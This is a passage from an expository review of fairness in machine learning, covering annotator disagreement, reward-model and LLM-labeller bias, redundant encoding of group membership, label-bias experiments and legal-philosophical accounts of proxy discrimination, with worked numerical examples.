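More recent studies differ on how much demographics explain. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, using details about the raters and hundreds of features of the texts. Their statistical model also allowed for some raters being stricter than others. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect on its own, but some did in combination with each other or with features of the text. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower scores than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher scores than younger liberals.

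*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that age and occupation do help to predict ratings in one of these two datasets, which covers how offensive Reddit comments are. Allowing for how strict each rater is may explain why the findings differ. The analysis by Maurer and colleagues covers only 262 raters of these comments, and if a few strict raters happen to be old, an analysis that ignores individual strictness will show an effect of age.

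In another dataset, Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 raters into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who replaced one half with the other would get somewhat different labels despite the similar demographics.

Demographic differences can remain even after accounting for how strict each annotator is. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related topics. After adjusting for individual strictness, they found that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. By contrast, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found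 generally small demographic differences in how people labelled posts about American elections. The effect of identity seems to depend on the task, as the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also concludes.

### Preference ratings

Developers use similar ratings to train large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's answers. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that raters chose. The developer then trains the language model further, a step called fine-tuning, to produce answers that score highly.

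A common formula links the scores *r* of answers A and B to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If 70 per cent of raters prefer a brief answer and 30 per cent a detailed one, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if every rater chose the brief answer seven times out of ten, so the scores don't show whether raters disagree with one another or are each undecided. In either case, a language model that simply maximised the score would give everybody brief answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the losses accumulate, because a person with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets answers that are unsuitable in all three.

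Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on their participants' ratings to test how much the choice of raters and the merging rule affect the finished model. Models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. The merging rule made a larger difference. The table gives the reduction in toxicity compared with models that had no fine-tuning.

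| How the ratings were merged | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept separately | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | 0.039 |

Part of this pattern may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the time, so requiring full agreement left little training data. Averaging and majority voting can be compared more fairly because both produce one label per item, and averaging did clearly better. But the outcome measured was toxicity, as scored by another language model, and lower toxicity does not show that the fine-tuned models represented minority views better.

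Reward models can also treat dialects differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and then on the same texts rewritten by computer in African American English. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the rewritten versions. All 17 also gave higher scores to the standard English versions of the answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward rewriting may therefore explain part of the results on the computer-rewritten texts. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) likewise found that reward models' preferences between the dialects varied with the task and the model.

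Such preferences can come from pretraining rather than from the raters, because developers start a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models that had the same preference data but different starting models. The models still differed systematically in the values their scores favoured, so better raters would not have removed the differences.

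### Labels written by other models

Language models now write many labels, because they are cheaper than human raters and spare people from reading abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a case in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on these labels performed as well as those trained on human labels.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared 75,223 labels from three language models with the votes of individual raters on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, to see whose judgements such labels reproduce. The models did not consistently agree more with any one group. For example, they agreed more with White raters on two of the datasets and more with non-White raters on a third. Even the largest differences were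 small, and disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. Those models are now old, and *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that the groups whose judgements are closest to a model's can differ between models.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, found that models often predict a group's average judgement better than an individual human rater does, even a rater from that group. One reason is that a single person's answer varies more than a model's.

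Fairness between raters is separate from fairness to the people whose words they judge. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models 35 short texts, each in both standard English and African American English. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Every model labelled them angry more often. The gap for "professional" was 77 points, but "professional" partly means following conventions, so the toxicity and anger results are better evidence of error.

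The findings of Brown and Törnberg are compatible. If raters of every race misjudge a dialect to a similar degree, a model that makes the same mistake will match all of their labels about equally well. A developer who checks only how well the model matches each group of raters will miss the disparity between writers who use the dialect and those who don't.

Labelling models also make mistakes that human raters mostly don't. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless comments that contained no "you" or similar word, and 51 per cent of those with four or more. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6 and 10 per cent. People address one another more often deep in a discussion, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising as conversations went on, while the human labels showed a slight fall. When Yue rewrote "you" in the third person, two-thirds of the false rise disappeared.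 The same error could produce a disparity between social groups if one group addressed other people more often.

Higher average agreement with human labels does not guarantee that a model's labels will show the same trends. In a sample of the comments, Haiku's ratings agreed with the crowd's better than those of Gemma, an open model from Google (0.31 against 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Gemma's labels showed the same slight fall as the human ones, and Haiku's did not.

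A model trained on faulty labels should learn their faults, whether a person or a model wrote them. The closest experimental evidence concerns whole texts rather than labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, had a language model write deliberately gender-biased biographies, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of these and real ones. It became better at identifying men's professions and worse at identifying women's. This shows that a model can pass on bias through training data, but the experiment did not measure how much bias passes through ordinary labels. Using another model as a judge may not expose the problem, since *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour models trained on data from models related to the judge.

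A more reliable check is to have people label some of the same items. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a set of human preferences to correct a larger set generated by a model. Yue's method chooses which comments people should label, and a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. But both methods treat the human labels as the standard, so they leave in any bias the human raters had.

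### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about how to handle items that raters label differently. On the traditional view, each item has a right answer and votes vary because raters are careless, tired or confused, so a majority vote or an average is a sensible way to recover the answer. On the other view, a split vote often accurately records a real division in public opinion, and merging the votes destroys that record.

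One argument for treating disagreement as noise is that raters often contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of research showing that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters from human feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Keeping every vote would treat inconsistent answers as if they reflected the raters' values. Apparent differences between groups can also arise by chance. Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to respond differently to slang and misspellings, but only because more of them had happened to receive certain posts.

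The purpose of the labels also matters. A platform with a written rule against threats wants to know whether a post breaks the rule, not how people feel about it. *Web(er) of Hate* considers a single label appropriate for such guidelines. If raters disagree, the platform can clarify the rule or train the raters better.

The strongest evidence on the other side is disagreement that follows a pattern. In the invented example, the same two people correctly dissent on every friendly post, which random carelessness would not produce. Maurer and colleagues found signs of a similar pattern in real data, where women may give higher scores to slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women. If most of the raters of such a post are men, a majority vote can hide the reaction of the people the post attacks.

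Developers can often distinguish noise from information by showing raters some items twice. A rater who reverses a verdict a week later is adding noise, while a minority of raters who repeat their verdicts and agree with one another are adding information. Majority voting discards these consistent minority judgements, and it removes noise only if the errors go in different directions. Ghafouri and colleagues found instead that the inconsistent answers leaned systematically to one side.

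The simplest way to keep individual votes is to train on the share of raters who chose each answer, so that a post with three toxic votes out of five gets 0.6 instead of "toxic". *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) lists more elaborate methods, including models that predict each rater's vote separately and models that learn a numerical profile of how each rater tends to vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, which avoids assuming that people of the same sex or race think alike.

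Scoring each post by its share of toxic votes would solve the platform's original problem. The 40 friendly posts would score 0.6 and the insulting ones 1.0, so a cut-off of 0.8 would separate them. But suppose some other posts insult speakers of the dialect in terms that only those speakers recognise. If two of the five raters voted these posts toxic, they would score 0.4, and any cut-off low enough to catch them would also catch the friendly posts. The platform would have to record who cast each vote and give more weight to raters who know the dialect, which means deciding openly whose judgement counts more. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, that treats every rule for combining them as a value judgement of this kind.

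None of these methods helps a group that is missing from the pool of raters. If no rater had known the dialect, all 40 friendly posts would have received five toxic votes, and the data would have shown no disagreement.

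## How neutral variables carry group membership into a model

Label bias produces a disparity only when the features contain information about group. Deleting race or sex from the data, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, usually fails to prevent the disparity because other features contain the same information. This is known as redundant encoding. A postcode can indicate race in a segregated city, and a first name on a CV usually indicates sex. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes for this reason that unawareness is generally not enough. The hospital programme's model produced a racial disparity even though it did not use race as a feature.

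### How features reveal a group

Some links between features and groups are easy to overlook. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study of Facebook users, in which the share of a user's friends who identified as gay men correlated strongly with the user's sexual orientation. A dataset can therefore contain information about people's orientation even if nobody recorded it.

A feature can also identify a few members of a group while revealing almost nothing about everyone else. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 women and none of 1,000 men mention a women's chess club in a job application. The correlation between mentioning the club and being a woman is only 0.1, but everyone who mentions it is a woman. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, warns that tests based on average correlation can miss such features, and that a flexible model can use them to treat part of a group differently.

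Features that are each weak evidence of group membership can be strong evidence when combined. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group have a characteristic, someone with it is four times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. Someone with three such characteristics, unrelated to one another within each group, is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely to belong to the first group, a probability of 98 per cent.

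*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from a public dataset of German loan applications. No woman in the data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so an applicant with both characteristics had to be a man. One applicant earned a good credit rating on a set of facts that included both characteristics and was enough to secure the rating. Only men could earn it on those grounds, although sex was not one of the facts.

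Written documents contain many more clues. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left out the gender field and used a language model to convert each applicant's CV, essays, references and transcripts into about 1,000 numbers. A simple statistical model could predict gender from these numbers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender with neutral wording, the AUC was still 0.813.

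### From a postcode to a disparity

The hiring example shows how redundant encoding can turn a biased label into a disparity. The managers approved 400 of the 1,000 people in group A but 300 of the 1,000 in group B, although 400 in each group could do the job. The firm now deletes group membership from the data and trains a model on a single feature, whether an applicant lives in the north or south of the city.

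In group A, 80 per cent of people live in the north, and in group B, 80 per cent live in the south. Within each group, able people are as likely as anyone else to live in the north, and so are the people the managers approved. The north therefore has 800 applicants from group A, of whom the managers approved 40 per cent, and 200 from group B, of whom they approved 30 per cent. In the south the numbers of applicants are the other way round. The recorded success rates are:

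North: (800 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.30) / 1,000 = (320 + 60) / 1,000 = 38 per cent.

South: (200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.30) / 1,000 = (80 + 240) / 1,000 = 32 per cent.

True ability does not differ between the areas, because 40 per cent of each group can do the job:

North: (800 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 40 per cent.

South: (200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 40 per cent.

The best possible model gives everyone in the north a score of 0.38 and everyone in the south a score of 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.35, the firm selects everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It therefore selects 800 of the 1,000 people in group A (80 per cent) and 200 of the 1,000 in group B (20 per cent).

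Of the 1,000 people selected, 400 can do the job, the same number the firm could expect from choosing at random. Postcode does not predict ability. It affects the scores only because it indicates a person's group and the managers misjudged one group. The cut-off then turned a 6-percentage-point gap between the areas' scores into a 60-point gap between the groups' selection rates. How much of that gap is due to the model is a separate question.

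Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, give the general formula behind this calculation. A model's prediction is an average of the label rates in each group, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to that group:

P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*) = Σ P(*Ỹ* = 1 | *x*, *a*) × P(*a* | *x*), summed over the groups *a*.

For someone in the north, this is 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.38. When a feature has no connection with the label except through group, as in this example, the difference it makes to the score is

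gap in label rates × difference in the probability of group membership = 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06.

If both groups were spread evenly across the city, the difference would be zero. If the city were completely segregated, the difference would be the full 0.10, and the same cut-off would select everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

Isley and colleagues tested a similar formula on the master's applications. They treated the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct. They made biased labels by adding an average of *b* points to the men's scores and subtracting the same average from the women's, which shifted the average gap by 2*b* in men's favor. After training models on these labels, they rewrote each application to make the applicant appear to be a man or a woman, and compared the predicted scores.

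The rewriting changed the estimated probability that an applicant was a man by 0.91 on average, so a model should pass on 91 per cent of the added advantage, or 1.82 points when *b* is 1. The measured gaps broadly followed this prediction. When *b* was 2.5, admitting the top 20 per cent of applicants by predicted score would have produced a class with almost no women and a lower average true score.

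### Damage that group comparisons miss

Jones and colleagues examined eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a protected attribute. A model could recognise a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.98 from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 from photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained new models. Accuracy fell significantly only in combinations where a model could recognise the group with an AUC above 0.9. Elsewhere, the correct labels in the other group mostly made up for the wrong ones, although label bias can still make predictions worse for everybody when the features do not reveal group.

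In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested how biased labels affect models trained to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by the manufacturer of the X-ray machine, because a model could identify it perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images into three random groups that no model could tell apart. In each test they took one group's patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories and relabelled 30 per cent of them as not dense.

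When the wrong labels affected images from Fujifilm machines, which made up 2.7 per cent of the total, the true positive rate for those images fell from 0.923 to 0.750. The rates for the other two manufacturers hardly changed. When the wrong labels affected one of the random groups, the true positive rate stayed at about 0.91 in all three groups if the researchers used correct labels to set the cut-off. It fell to about 0.83 in all three if they used labels with the same errors as the training data.

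An auditor who compared the three random groups would find no disparity, even though the model was missing more dense tissue in each of them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that trace the outlines of structures in images, where suppressing group information worked no better than ordinary training. Deleting group information can therefore remove a disparity without repairing the damage the labels caused.

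### Flipped labels and missing groups

Many accounts of algorithmic discrimination blame training sets that contain too few people from a disadvantaged group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared this problem with label bias in eight settings, each pairing a dataset with a protected attribute. The datasets cover income, reoffending, violent crime in American communities, employment, credit, chest X-rays and skin conditions. The models never received the protected attribute as a feature.

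To create under-representation, the researchers removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed the same percentages of that group's positive labels to negative. They did not alter the test data. They then measured the gap in true positive rates (the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's). They also trained a separate model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and used its AUC to measure how much those features reveal about the attribute.

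The table gives average gaps over ten runs. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap with no added bias.

| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap with no added bias | Gap with 20% of positives flipped | Gap with all positives flipped | Gap with the group missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.55* | 0.21* |
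| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43* | 0.63* | 0.29* |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Crime (violent crime), race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67* | 0.28 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| German (credit), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25* | 0.06 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09* | 0.48* | 0.06* |
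| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16* | 0.28* | 0.11 |

The contrast is clearest between the Adult and Compas data. In the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, the other features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. The gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the women's positive labels, and to 0.55 when they flipped them all. In the Compas data, the features predicted race with an AUC of only 0.69, and no amount of flipping changed the gap significantly. Flipping labels still damaged the Compas model, but the damage spread across both groups, as it did in the mammogram experiment. The true positive rate fell for White defendants as well as Black ones.

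Datasets differ in many ways besides how well their features predict the protected attribute, so Ceccon and colleagues also removed features from the Adult and Folktables data one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with that attribute. As the remaining features predicted the attribute less well, flipped labels had less effect on the gap. The change was larger for sex in the Adult data, where the full set of features had been more predictive. This is better evidence that redundant encoding makes label bias more harmful to the affected group, although removing features also removes information about the outcome.

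Under-representation mattered much less. The gap grew significantly only for sex in the Adult data and sex in the chest X-rays. In the Adult data, removing 80 per cent of the women raised the gap by only 0.01. Removing all of them raised it to 0.21, the same gap that resulted from flipping a fifth of their positive labels. For marital status, removing the whole disadvantaged group made the gap smaller. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise reports simulations in which under-sampling a group hardly changed its selection rate.

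A likely explanation is that a model can learn about one group from another when the features relate to the outcome similarly in both. Under-representation should then matter more when that relationship differs between groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a 2018 study of commercial software that identified people's gender from photographs of faces. The software's error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. He suggests that training mainly on pictures of white men may explain such errors. In the newer experiments on skin conditions, however, removing every patient with dark skin from the training data raised the gap only from 0.09 to 0.11, not a significant change.

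Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better than including it with biased labels. With 20 per cent of the positive labels flipped, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight settings. But in every setting except marital status, the difference was no larger than its standard deviation, so the evidence is weak. The researchers warn developers not to use the results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing models, where it is more useful than in training.

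Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets "unbiased", but explain in a footnote that they mean only random samples of the original datasets. The Compas labels, for example, still depend on which offences came to official attention. The experiments therefore show the effect of the bias the researchers added, but not how large the gaps would be if measured against true outcomes.

### When more information makes predictions worse

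When labels are biased, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting extra information to help or at least do no harm. This is correct if the label is the true outcome, or if its errors are random noise unrelated to the features.

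Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Ỹ* the label. A small model uses the features *X*, and a large model also uses the feature *Z*. Both are the best possible predictors of the label from the information they have. If *f* is the large model's prediction, the theorem gives the difference between the two models' average squared errors in predicting the true outcome:

error of large model − error of small model = E[Var(*Ỹ* | *X*)] − E[Var(*Ỹ* | *X*, *Z*)] − 2 × E[Cov(*f*, *Y* | *X*)].

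The two variance terms together measure how much *Z* improves predictions of the label. This improvement is never negative. The covariance term measures whether *Z* moves the predictions in the right direction among people who are alike in their other features. If those the large model scores higher are no more likely to have the true outcome, the covariance is zero. The large model is then worse at predicting the true outcome by exactly as much as it is better at predicting the label.

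The theorem leads to a simpler test if each unit of *Z* changes the prediction by a fixed, nonzero amount. The developer should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same other features, its average correlation with the true outcome is zero or runs in the opposite direction to its average correlation with the label.

The postcode in the hiring example meets this condition, because it correlates with the managers' verdicts but not with ability. Without the postcode, the model would give everyone a score of 700/2,000, or 0.35. The average squared errors are:

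| Model | Error in predicting the managers' verdicts | Error in predicting ability |
|---|---|---|
| Without postcode | 0.2275 | 0.2425 |
| With postcode | 0.2266 | 0.2434 |

The postcode reduces the error measured against the managers' verdicts by 0.0009 and increases the other error by the same amount. An ordinary test against those verdicts would show only the improvement. The differences are tiny, but with a cut-off of 0.35 the postcode leads the firm to select 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other.

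In the paper's main example, a model predicts future arrests as a proxy for future crime. Suppose two people have each been arrested four times. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where 80 per cent of offences lead to an arrest, and the other in a neighbourhood where 50 per cent do. The first person has probably committed about five offences and the second about eight. If where people live has little effect on how often they offend, the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood is likely to commit fewer offences in future.

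The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood may face more arrests despite offending less. Suppose that each person's future offending is halfway between their own past level and an average of 6.5 offences. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood will then commit 5.75 offences and be arrested 4.6 times, while the other will commit 7.25 and be arrested about 3.6 times. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves a model's prediction of arrests but moves its prediction of offending in the wrong direction.

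Arrest data alone cannot show whether a real neighbourhood feature behaves like this. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. They had real records of later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the area improved predictions of offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than people arrested elsewhere who had the same age and number of past arrests. It made the predictions worse if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. A developer who cannot observe offending has to decide which assumption is more plausible.

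In health care, researchers can check the result against recorded illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future medical costs, using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their original patients. The larger model had 150 features, including age, sex, race, current health and past spending. The smaller one had 128 features, all about current health.

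They then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients. It still used cost as its label, so an organisation that cannot replace a biased label may be able to reduce the harm by choosing its features more carefully.

### The price of removing features

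The usual objection to removing features that reveal group membership is that it makes decisions less accurate. Barocas and the law professor Andrew Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, point out that many of these features are also relevant to the decision. They conclude that the only way to ensure decisions never systematically disadvantage protected groups is to make all decisions less accurate. According to Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, lenders typically remove features that their reviewers identify as proxies (a term whose definition is disputed), and their models' predictions get worse.

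But developers usually measure accuracy against the labels. When the labels are biased, some of the accuracy lost by removing a feature comes from no longer repeating the bias. If the firm in the hiring example deleted the postcode, its model would match the labels less closely but predict ability slightly better.

Isley and colleagues found the same thing with the master's applications. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria that the staff considered relevant, and had a language model score every application on each one. These scores predicted gender much less accurately than the full text did, with an AUC of 0.617. Models that used only the criteria were worse at predicting the biased labels than models that used the full text, but they were better at predicting the officers' original scores and selected more women.

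This test was favourable because the staff helped to choose the criteria and the programme's own scores served as the true outcome. Relevant criteria also do not protect against a bias that favours one of them. When the researchers simulated labels biased towards degrees in economics, business and engineering, the models based on the criteria selected weaker classes as that bias increased.

When the labels are accurate and the groups truly differ, requiring a model to give both groups the same range of risk scores causes errors. Breast cancer is rare in men, for example, so a model that had to meet this requirement for men and women would make many mistakes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result to set a lower limit on such mistakes. If a model has to flag the same share of both groups, their error rates must add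 up to at least the difference between their true rates of disease. If those rates are 30 and 10 per cent, the two error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, and all of the errors may occur in one group.

Parikh and colleagues also tested methods for removing group information from inside a model, and found that most left much of it in place. In one comparison on the Adult data, an effective method reduced the gap in selection rates between groups from 0.40 to 0.04. But the AUC for predicting income fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the gap in error rates rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

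A less drastic version of the method made the groups look alike only among people with the same label. It reduced the gap in error rates to 0.08 and kept the AUC at 0.86. But this version depends on the labels. If the managers in the hiring example had wrongly recorded an able person as "not good", this version would group that person with people who could not do the job. The AUC and the gaps in error rates are also calculated as if the labels were correct, so they do not show what would be lost by removing group information from a dataset with biased labels.

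Developers can sometimes modify a feature instead of keeping it unchanged or deleting it. Sharma gives the example of the length of a borrower's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the value so that very long histories no longer identify older people, while the model can still use differences between shorter ones.

A random sample with known true outcomes can expose label bias and can also show what a feature contributes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend using one to compare sets of features, even when it is too small to train a model on. The sample still has to be fairly large. If the hiring firm gave paid trials to 100 people from each area, its estimate of the difference in ability would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, more than twice the 6-point difference in the managers' records. With 500 people from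 each area, the margin would be about 6 points.

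## When a variable counts as a proxy for race or sex

Lenders remove features that their reviewers consider proxies for race or sex, but the reviewers have no agreed definition of a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, finds no consensus among American courts or among programmers. Courts have called location and ancestry proxies for race, for example, but have declined to say the same of hairstyles closely associated with race.

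Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, considers someone who uses a feature *P*, such as a postcode, to select people with *T*, the trait a model predicts, such as repaying a loan. Hellman asks when *P* is a proxy for a protected attribute *S*, such as race. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the "hard proxy problem", as opposed to the practical problem of keeping such features out of a model. Hellman sorts the existing answers by whether they rely on statistics, history or intentions.

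### Why correlation is not enough

By the simplest definition, *P* is a proxy for *S* whenever the two correlate. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that too many features would then qualify. The correlation also depends on the population. It might be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in the state of Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An auditor who is free to choose the population and the measure could go "proxy fishing" and call a great many features proxies.

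A feature's correlation with race or sex does not show that a model uses it. Someone who calls postcode a proxy for race may mean only that postcodes reveal race, or may mean that a model relies on them in place of race. Tschantz calls the first "capacity" and the second "use". *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires both, so a proxy must correlate with a protected group and influence the output. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues propose tests of capacity and use to help identify direct discrimination under EU law.

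A feature can have both properties and still not seem discriminatory. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, discuss a 1993 case in which a company fired a man whose pension was about to vest. His pension depended on his years of service, which correlate with age. The US Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, so firing him was not in itself age discrimination. The case would have been different if the company had targeted employees by pension status because it assumed they were older. The main accounts disagree about how the correlation has to be connected to the decision.

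### The statistical account

For Prince and Schwarcz, a feature that disproportionately harms a protected group is a proxy if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from that disproportionate effect. To find out, an auditor can check whether *P* still predicts *T* after taking *S* into account. In the strictest version of the test, *P* is a proxy only if it adds nothing once the auditor knows *S*:

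Pr(*T* | *P*, *S*) = Pr(*T* | *S*), where Pr stands for probability.

The postcode in the hiring example meets this condition, because it predicts the managers' verdicts only by indicating an applicant's group.

The account works best for insurance. In an example from Prince and Schwarcz, a life insurer cannot legally use genetic information. Based on its model, the insurer charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer knew everyone's genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information.

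Membership in the group also correlates with race, but it would probably predict claims just as well after the insurer took race into account. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that membership is not a proxy for race, even if the model makes Black customers pay more. Hellman uses a simpler version of the case, in which the group supports people with a particular genetic disease.

This can happen without the insurer intending it, or even knowing that its model uses the Facebook group. Prince and Schwarcz object to such pricing even though it predicts claims accurately. In their view, laws against using genetic information exist to prevent certain outcomes, however they come about, such as people with worrying test results struggling to find work.

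Hellman's counterexample is unintended redlining. In the mid-twentieth century, American banks and insurers commonly refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. In Hellman's example, a bank's model has no data on race but learns to use postcodes, and it rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. Postcode also indicates wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment after the bank took race into account. Hellman infers that Prince and Schwarcz cannot call postcode a proxy for race.

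This inference depends on reading their definition as requiring that postcode predict repayment *only* through race, whereas they wrote "at least in part". Suppose that 80 per cent of borrowers in the north of a city are White and 80 per cent in the south are Black. In the north, 8 per cent of White borrowers and 12 per cent of Black borrowers default. In the south, the figures are 18 and 22 per cent. The overall default rates are:

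North: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 12 = 8.8 per cent.

South: 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 22 = 21.2 per cent.

The areas differ by 12.4 percentage points overall and by 10 points among borrowers of the same race, so race accounts for 2.4 points of the difference. Postcode is a proxy for race only on the looser reading.

The looser reading deals with Hellman's counterexample but has much the same problem as defining proxies by correlation. If race helps to predict repayment among borrowers who are otherwise alike, almost any feature that correlates with race will get some of its predictive power from race, so someone has to decide how much makes the feature a proxy.

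To apply either version, we also need to know why a feature predicts the outcome. American insurers use credit records to set the price of car insurance, and critics call these records a proxy for income. The critics would be right if poorer drivers had worse credit and claimed more often for small losses. Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence favours a different explanation, that credit records indicate how careful people are.

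### The historical account

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025), Johnson argues that a feature *P* is a proxy for a protected trait *S* if past discrimination against people with *S* explains why a decision-maker who uses *P* picks out the people they do. Nobody has to choose the proxy on purpose, but the feature has to be "meaningfully about" the protected group. The paper's subtitle, "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", uses "intentional" first in the everyday sense of deliberate and then in the philosophical sense of being about something.

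Unintended redlining is the case that best supports this account. Past discrimination helps explain why Black borrowers are concentrated in certain postcodes. Postcodes also indicate income, but under this account they still count as a proxy for race, because discrimination helped cause the differences in income too.

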